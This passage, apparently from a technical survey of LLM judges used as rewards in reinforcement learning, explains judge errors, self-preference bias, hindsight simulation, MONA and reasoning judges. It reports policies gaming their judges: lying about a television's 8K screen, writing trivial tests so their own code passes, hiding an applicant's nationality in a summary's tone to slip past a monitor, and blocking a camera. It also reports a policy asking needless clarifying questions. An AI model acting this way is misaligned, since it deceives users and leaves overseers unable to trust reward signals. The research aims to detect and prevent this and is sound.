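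The 15–28% that remained under the strong judge is harder to interpret. A judge whose verdicts vary on borderline criteria will newly credit some of them by chance, even if the policy has learned nothing, so the rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level at any one time. The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, an agreement score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge was clearly lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of its apparent errors may have been theirs.

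### How judges misread a criterion

A language model sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of failure, which were almost equally common. One medical criterion in the study requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Three invented answers show how a judge could wrongly credit this criterion.

- An answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but it never mentions dilution. The judge gives full credit for part of a compound requirement. This kind made up 36.0% of cases.
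- An answer says only that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. The judge works out the reason for itself and treats the unstated explanation as if the answer had given it (34.6%).
- An answer says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy. The judge accepts a related fact, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. As training went on, the policy got more credit from the same kinds of error rather than from new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures belong to rubric checking in general and aren't quirks of one model.

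Further training can reduce some of this carelessness. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts when it receives a set of rules all at once and when it receives each rule separately. Training Gemma-4-31B with GRPO to make the combined verdicts match the separate ones cut its inconsistency rate on held-out cases from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained judge also reasoned about each rule in more depth. But a consistent judge can still be wrong in the same way both times. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their models grade each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

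### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy trained on medicine with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4%. The reversal therefore came from what the judges had to look for, not from weaker judges in the rubric-based evaluation.

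In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims grew with it. On the same question, versions of the policy that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to make more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect barely changed. The answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

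The rubrics encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. In the earlier example, adding both the advice to see a doctor and an invented statistic raises an answer's reward from 0.7 to 0.8, even if the judge makes no mistakes. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the biggest increase in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for error-checking criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

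Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead or ramble. They haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. That would take an experiment that changed the weights, added criteria against bad content or rewrote the rubrics as the policy trained. A rubric can also leave out what happens after the answer, such as whether advice that reads well works when someone follows it.

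A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, according to GPT-5.4 alone. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. So misapplied criteria accounted for part of the loss. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

HealthBench shows how an outside benchmark can fail to detect the problem. The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but when the panel rated its answers to HealthBench questions without using rubrics, the overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. The higher score is not independent confirmation that the answers improved, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and criteria for including content make up 76.1% of their weight.

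The main weakness of this evidence is that the panel consists of language models. The experts checked only whether models could apply individual criteria, and no people compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may also have affected its result, because they told the judges to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. Many readers would agree with that rule, but a patient who wanted thorough coverage might be less bothered by the length. Each training run also used a single random seed. Still, all three judges on the panel preferred the original model, each on between 68% and 73% of questions.

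### Judges that favour their own kind

Even when a standard is complete, the preferences of the model applying it can affect its verdicts. Language models often favour text from themselves or from models in the same family, a tendency known as self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this tendency persists when every criterion has an objectively correct verdict in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and then each judged whether the solutions would pass particular tests. The correct verdicts came from running the programs.

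For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly passed a program that had failed a test. They then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failing programs twice as often as those from unrelated models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
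|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 |

GPT-5, the most accurate judge, had by far the highest ratio. This is partly because a judge can have a high ratio while making few errors. For example, one that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's has a ratio of 20. GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot because it is a better programmer, but when programs were sorted into four groups by how hard they were to judge, its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of them. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge's remaining errors are impartial.

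The bias varies between tasks and models. On IFEval, where simple programs can check whether an answer followed its instructions, only two judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel's verdict justified, but the Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their choices with human labels and with the choices of six control judges. Most related pairs of judge and writer still show a positive bias.

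Judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise the style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that rewording answers to hide who wrote them reduces harmful self-preference. Some bias remains because a judge also favours answers that share its opinions, and removing that preference would mean separating its verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges assigned a higher probability to text from their own model family, and that adjusting for this reduced their estimated preference for that family by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link between family preference and how predictable the text was, so the cause remains unsettled.

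Some preferences concern values rather than authorship. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines scalar reward models built on Llama and Gemma base models. The Llama-based models prefer words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based models prefer words related to communion, such as warmth and care for others. This difference originates in the base models. To study how it develops, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with the same settings and preference data.

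Developers can train a judge against some of these biases. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers that varied in order, length, format or source model but not in meaning. Together with other training, this raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human annotators from 69.6% to 76.8%. The experiments measured the judge's verdicts but didn't use the judge to train a policy.

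### Whether the policy inherits the judge's preferences

Self-preference distorts a ranking of different models, but its effect on training is less obvious. GRPO compares only answers from the same policy, so if the judge gives them all the same bonus, it cancels out. The bias can affect training only if it favours some of the policy's answers over others. That could happen if the judge gives higher scores to the answers that most resemble its own writing or agree with its opinions. Training would then push the policy towards those answers.

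In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues state as a general principle that rewards from AI feedback inherit the judge's blind spots. There is little direct evidence that a judge's own preferences reach the policy. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but leave testing this to future work. *Preference Leakage* (2025) offers related evidence. It found that a judge favoured student models trained on the judge's own output, with an average preference leakage score of 23.6%. The score fell to 8.9% when the students had learned from a different model in the judge's series, and to 2.8% when they had learned from a model in another series. This shows that a student can acquire traits a judge likes, but these students did so by imitating another model's answers, not through reinforcement learning on the judge's scores.

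Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, trained a model on its own outputs, so it had no text from the judge to copy. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, wrote five continuations of each of many number sequences. A second copy, told that it loved a particular animal, acted as judge. For each sequence, the researchers labelled as preferred the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction compared with a neutral one, and as rejected the continuation whose probability rose least. They then trained the first model on these pairs with DPO and asked it to choose its favourite animal.

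The model learned only from which of its own number lists the judge preferred, with no text about animals. For lions, the trained model gave the animal a higher probability than an unbiased control did on 96% of questions, compared with 4% when the researchers reversed the labels. The figures were 80% and 2% for cats, but 44% and 28% for pandas, so the preference for pandas didn't clearly transfer.

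This method uses the judge's internal probabilities, whereas a generative judge normally writes its verdict. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that had to name the better of two lists. When the judge's bias came only from the instruction, they compared training on its choices with training on the reversed choices. Training on the original choices gave the target animal a higher probability on only 0% to 34% of questions, whereas a successful transfer would have produced figures well above 50%. When a judge had acquired the preference through earlier training, the preference transferred better for lions and pandas but still failed to transfer for cats.

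*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides the most direct test, because its policies trained with GRPO on a judge's scores. The policies, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A judge built on the same model preferred one animal, because of either an instruction or earlier training, and scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. Every run had a twin that started from identical weights but had a judge with a different favourite animal. After 80 steps, Kim and Choi measured whether the two policies' preferences had moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences.

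The experiment covered 46 combinations of model, list type, judge type and animal pair, after excluding two in which the policy produced too few valid lists. In 17 of the 46, the policy picked up the judge's preference, at a 5% false discovery rate, which accounts for the number of tests. A follow-up experiment checked the cause by training on the average of both judges' scores for every list, which removed only the difference between the judges. The policies changed as much as before, but no longer picked up the judge's preference in either of the two combinations tested.

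The judge's preference reached the policy through small features of the lists. A judge with a favourite animal gave slightly higher scores to lists of invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or to lists whose numbers tended to be larger or smaller. Because the policy shared the judge's underlying model, making those lists more likely could also make the animal's name more likely. Judges from the other model family, or with 8 billion parameters, still gave biased scores but favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. If the result extends to ordinary judges, the risk is greatest when the policy and judge come from the same model, as they do in DeepSeek-V4.

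The effects were small. In the 17 successful combinations, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between twin runs by roughly 2% to 18%. Among the combinations where the researchers sampled answers, the animal the policy named shifted in only two. They repeated the experiment with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. At the final step, the policy's preferences had moved detectably in six of twelve combinations, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. When the policy described its own manner, its choices changed by at most one percentage point.

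These experiments show that a judge's scores can transmit a preference that appears in no rubric. They don't show how much this matters in ordinary training, where policies are much larger and judges write verdicts about quality. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) offers some contrary evidence from a more realistic task, training agents to act as caregivers. It used a Qwen model as the training judge, and a DeepSeek judge ranked the same conversations almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.84 on every part of the reward. It concludes that its policy was unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family. This agreement makes a large family bias less likely, but the two judges could share a bias, and a correlation of 0.84 doesn't rule out a small one. In the animal experiments, the part of the score that transmitted the preference was only 0.4% to 4% of the judges'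 total effect.

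## When the judge sees only the immediate response

A judge can apply its criteria correctly and impartially and still reward harmful advice, because the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television asks a shop's chatbot about three sets. Set A ($1,850) and set B ($1,500) have 8K screens, but set C ($1,000) doesn't. The chatbot can read the specifications, but the customer can't. The judge rates how well the conversation served the customer, and it can't read the specifications either.

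The table shows an invented rating, given as the conversation ends, alongside the value of what the customer does next. The formula for this later value comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The value is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid.

| Reply | Customer's decision | Immediate rating (−1 to 1) | Later value |
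|---|---|---|---|
| "C has 8K, and it's the cheapest" | Buys C | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| "A has 8K and a superb picture" | Buys A | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| "C lacks 8K, so you'd need B, for $500 more" | Buys B | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| "I'm not sure any of these would suit you" | Buys nothing | −0.5 | 0.00 |

If these ratings were the reward, GRPO would give the lie an advantage of +1.34 and the most useful reply an advantage of −0.45. The ratings are reasonable given what the judge can see, since the first reply is clear and promises what the customer wants. A judge with the specifications would catch this lie, but it would have no similar reference for checking whether a message to an estranged brother will end or prolong a quarrel.

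Real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, or in which Claude took over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner, got a thumbs up more often than average. The rate was well below average when the conversation showed that users had already acted on such scripts, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average, probably because they hadn't noticed the harm, so waiting for a person's later opinion doesn't always help.

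### Judging after simulated consequences

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method by Liang and colleagues, the policy advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A language model acting as a world model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the requirement. The judge then compares two conversations and chooses the better one, whereas in the baseline it chooses before learning the outcome. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the world model and the customer, who was also the judge.

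They trained Llama-2-7B on the resulting preferences with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on. Ratings and utility (their term for later value) both range from −1 to 1.

| When the judge chose | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the policy's own 7B model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

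Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought the wrong product. The baseline's utility was −0.51 with DPO, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons. PPO, which generates new answers during training, exploited the immediate judgement more.

A study with 200 people tested two further policies, based on Llama-3-8B. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the baseline 3.74 out of 5 and RLHS 3.69, so a developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either policy. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the baseline and 3.71 for RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the baseline and 23% for RLHS.

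The last row of the table shows that an inaccurate simulation can still help. Liang and colleagues attribute this to keeping the policy's sales pitch out of the world model's prompt, so that the pitch can't change the predicted outcome. A judge that sees only the immediate response, by contrast, relies on expectations that the policy has just shaped. If the world model wrongly predicts that some 8K sets lack 8K, honest recommendations lose some reward, but lying about set C gains nothing.

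This protects against false claims about a product, but the policy still influences which product the customer buys. If the world model consistently overrated expensive sets, the policy could learn to recommend them, just as policies exploit other systematic errors. The experiment tested a weaker world model, but not one deliberately given this bias.

How far ahead the judge needs to look depends on how much later consequences matter. Suppose each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If the judge sees *N* steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

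$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This covers only the consequences beyond step *N* and assumes that the judge sees the earlier ones accurately. The shopping task needed little foresight, because one fact settled whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

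### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Some replies are valuable because of what they let the user say next. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied complete code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked how the function should split the text and handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong.

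Their multiturn-aware reward scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f)\big]$$

Here *m*_j is the reply at turn *j*, *t*_{1:j} is the conversation up to and including that reply, and *f* is a possible continuation, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reward *R*\* for the whole conversation adds a measure of task success to a judge's score for qualities such as interactivity, then subtracts a penalty for length. *R*\* is averaged over several continuations. In the example, looking two or three turns ahead gave the clarifying questions a much higher reward than the code, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

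Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and compared it with the original model prompted to ask questions. Online DPO raised the share of problems solved from 11.0% to 13.0% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

The training also made the policy ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. The interactivity score may have encouraged this, since a judge can rate a question as engaging even when the user has already given the answer. Some participants complained that the assistant asked them to repeat information.

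### Judging the steps of a long task

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent operating software may take 50 to 200 actions before it learns whether it succeeded. GRPO then gives every action in the attempt, including the useless ones, the same advantage. A judge can score each action separately, but an action's value may not be clear until later.

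*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score actions after each attempt was over. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. The judge was JEV, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The training software added JEV's scores, relative to the average for the group of attempts, to the usual GRPO advantage.

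The question the judge was asked mattered as much as the hindsight. With the outcome as the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy completed 72.8% of tasks. It completed 82.9% when JEV also judged whether each action had helped achieve the goal, but only 69.3% when JEV instead judged whether the task would succeed after each action. A judge that can read the whole attempt will give nearly the same answer to the second question at every step. When asked that question, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, compared with 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped.

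When JEV acted as the agent itself, it completed only 14.7% of the tasks that required steps in a particular order, often putting the mug on the table before heating it. The policy it helped train completed 86.8% of them. To act well, an agent must predict that putting down an unheated mug will fail the task, whereas a judge reading the full record can see what went wrong.

Hindsight can also show which actions need feedback. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the complete record to find the actions that contributed to a failure, then trained the policy to correct them. Training this way beat giving feedback after every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average across two agent benchmarks.

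But the judge must be able to follow the record. On the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy dropped sharply for records longer than 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than chance. They also tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls or retried actions that couldn't work. A policy could exploit either tendency by adding such calls or retries.

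The way training combines step scores can increase the reward for padding. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identified adding up these scores as a major cause of reward hacking. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1.9, and five filler steps scoring 0.8 each would raise the total to 5.9. The researchers reduced the problem by using the lowest future score instead of the sum. In this example, the lowest score is 0.2 with or without the filler.

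### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the policy only on the reward for its current step. An overseer, which can be a person or a judge model, supplies the long view by predicting how useful the step will be. For step *i*, the two kinds of training maximise

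$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^I + r_i^A$$

where *r*_i^I is the immediate reward and *r*_i^A is the overseer's approval. The approval must come from a prediction and not from observing what the step led to.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn a reward that neither could earn alone. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash policy first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct but didn't check whether they covered the problem. Invented rewards show how this creates an opening:

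| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit to the tests, ordinary | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the later reward easier to earn. MONA removes this incentive, even though the judge can't detect that the tests are trivial. In the experiment, the policy from ordinary training earned a higher reward than the MONA policy, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

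In another experiment, the policy had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the policy to hide nationality in the tone of the summary without triggering the monitor. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality made the ordinarily trained policy's decisions much less accurate but had almost no effect on the MONA policy's.

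MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, including good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts thought was a mistake until later play showed its strength. An overseer who agreed with them would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval exactly reflects how well an expert would do from the next position, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert, measured by the environment's reward. If approval exactly reflects how well a perfect player would do, the policy becomes optimal. Between these cases, its performance depends on how far ahead the overseer can see.

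The overseer also has to resist deception, because the policy can still gain by making a single step look better than it is. The false claim about the television is such a step, and MONA would reinforce it if the overseer believed it. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't solve this kind of problem and needs to be combined with better oversight of individual steps. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

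Replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one is difficult even in a small test. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a grid game in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original experiment's released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When simple learned classifiers served as the overseer, Heath's best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

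### Choosing between hindsight and foresight

Rewards based on later outcomes can teach a policy things its judge wouldn't have predicted, but they also reward any hidden strategy that makes the outcome look good. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by basing the approval reward on a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary was rewarded according to that decision. The policy again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, even though it was still optimising one step at a time.

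They cite this result as a warning about methods such as RLHS. But the shopping task differs from the loan task because the policy can't change whether a television has 8K, so checking the purchase exposes a lie. In the loan task, the outcome measure itself rewarded using nationality, so looking further ahead only strengthened the incentive to use it. Hindsight is therefore safer when the outcome measure is sound and the policy can't influence it. ALFWorld meets both conditions, so its results don't show how a hindsight judge would respond to a hidden strategy that appeared to work.

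A developer can also let the policy optimise over a few steps and rely on approval for the later ones. In the camera game, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's predictions were noisy, but it also made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera.

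## Training judges to reason before they score

A judge that believes a false claim will reward it, no matter how far ahead the judge looks. Some judges believe false claims because they give a verdict before working anything out. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Think-J* with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One response is a bare list in the right order. The other begins "The answer is" and puts 9.11 first. A judge that comments only briefly prefers the second response, praising its format and accuracy. A judge trained to reason first works out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and picks the bare list.

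Developers train judges to reason because prompting alone doesn't reliably make their verdicts more accurate. RewardBench is a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known. Llama-3-8B scored 68.8% on it when it gave its verdict immediately, but 58.8% when prompted to reason first. The instruction to reason made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B's score.

### How to make a reasoning judge

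The first step is to collect pairs of answers in which the better one is known. It can be the answer that people chose or, for a mathematics problem, the one that reaches the right result. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 17,000 of them, a model altered an ordinary user request and answered the altered version, and this became the worse answer to the original request. If the request was for a vegetarian dinner for four, the worse answer might be a good menu that includes chicken. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems.

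In the second step, called distillation, the judge learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model writes out its reasoning on some of the examples, and ordinary next-token training teaches the judge to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used about 8,700 of these examples from models including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told these models which answer was better and asked them to explain why.

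Revealing the verdict can weaken a judge's training. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. When their model couldn't find the right answer unaided, they sometimes put it in the prompt. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that imitates such critiques may learn to defend a verdict without learning how to reach one.

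The third step is reinforcement learning, and the judge is now the policy being trained. It writes several judgements of the same example, the software compares each verdict with the known answer, and GRPO reinforces the judgements that match. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict.

When the judge gives a score instead of choosing between two answers, a near miss should earn more than a wild guess. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use a reward based on the squared error. If the known score is *s* and the judge's score is *ŝ*, the reward is

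$$r(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{M-(\hat{s}-s)^2}{M}, \qquad M=(u-l)^2$$

where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest possible scores. An invalid score earns −1. Their scale runs from 0 to 9, so *M* is 81. If the known score is 7 and the judge says 4, the reward is (81 − 9) / 81, or about 0.89.

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so a score three points out can be penalized despite its seemingly generous reward of 0.89. Suppose the judge's four attempts at this example give scores of 7, 6, 4 and 9. The rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.89 and 0.95, and the advantages are +1.00, +0.71, −1.57 and −0.14. Training therefore pushes hard against the reasoning that led to the 4.

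In this study, most of the judge's improvement seems to have come from imitation. After the second step, 5–10% of the judge's outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated text endlessly. Reinforcement learning cut this to below 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of its benefit to that reduction.

### Four recipes compared

Four of the main recipes share this outline. They differ in what they reward and in what else they ask the judge to do.

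| Judge | Reasoning imitated first | Reward | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Mostly its own correct judgements | +1 if the best answer gets the top score, otherwise −1 | Writes its own principles, then critiques each answer against them |
| J1 | None | 1 for a correct verdict, otherwise 0 | Sees each pair in both orders |
| RM-R1 | A stronger model's | +1 for a correct verdict, otherwise −1 | Writes a rubric for conversation, or first solves the problem itself for mathematics and code |
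| Think-J | DeepSeek-R1's, on 707 chosen examples | 1 for a correct verdict, a penalty for bad format, and a term for strength of preference | States how much better the winner is, from 1 to 3 |

The choice between 0 and −1 for a wrong verdict shouldn't matter, because GRPO turns any reward with only two values into the same advantages. But when Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, their 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. These benchmarks have only 205 and 350 pairs, so the changes are probably due to chance, and differences of a few points between recipes on such small tests are weak evidence that one recipe is better.

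The additions have clearer effects. Chen and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when the judge also wrote its own rubrics and sorted questions by type, and to 91.4% when it was first trained to imitate a stronger model. In one example, a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge trained without imitation chose the longer, tidier list. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight in its rubric, identified symptoms on that list that weren't typical of the disease, and chose the other answer.

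Criteria help only if they are good. In an early test for DeepSeek-GRM, GPT-4o scored 76.1% on a set of difficult pairs without written principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with principles filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B gained more, scoring 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with filtered ones. Reinforcement learning filters principles in a similar way, by making those that lead to correct verdicts more likely.

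DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. Its average over several benchmarks rose from 69.9 with one judgement to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 when a second model discarded the less reliable half of the judgements. Doing this in training would take a lot of compute, because one pass of the original DeepSeekMath run would need nearly 300 million judgements at 32 per answer.

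Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to make their judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. On one benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right 59.2% of the time in one order but only 39.1% in both. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders raised the share it got right in both to 43.9%. A judge that scored one answer at a time reached 53.8%, though it gave 9.4% of the pairs equal scores. They trained this judge from the same pairs, with a reward of 1 when the better answer got the higher score.

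A judge can also exploit its own reward during training. Huang and colleagues limited preference strength to three levels because their model tended to push scores to the extremes.

### Training policies with reasoning judges

Studies of these recipes mainly report accuracy on fixed benchmarks, and the DeepSeek-GRM paper left the model's use in reinforcement learning to future work. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that reason also train better policies. Their reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also labelled the judges' training data, scoring about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The judges therefore learned its standard for a good answer, although it never supplied a policy's reward directly.

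The non-reasoning judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained to give a score without reasoning first. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. With a reasoning judge, a full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which were used to run the judge.

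Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then collapsed. A larger judge generally delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak but didn't prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the original policy, at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but this didn't prevent the collapse either.

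Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again received nearly the maximum score from their judge, but this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge was less successful. Its policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher than those of policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size and then fell, though less severely.

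### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed answers using Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100. Perfect agreement scores 100, chance-level agreement scores 0, and large disagreements count more than small ones. In the table, "full reasoning" means the judge was trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, then trained with reinforcement learning.

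| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
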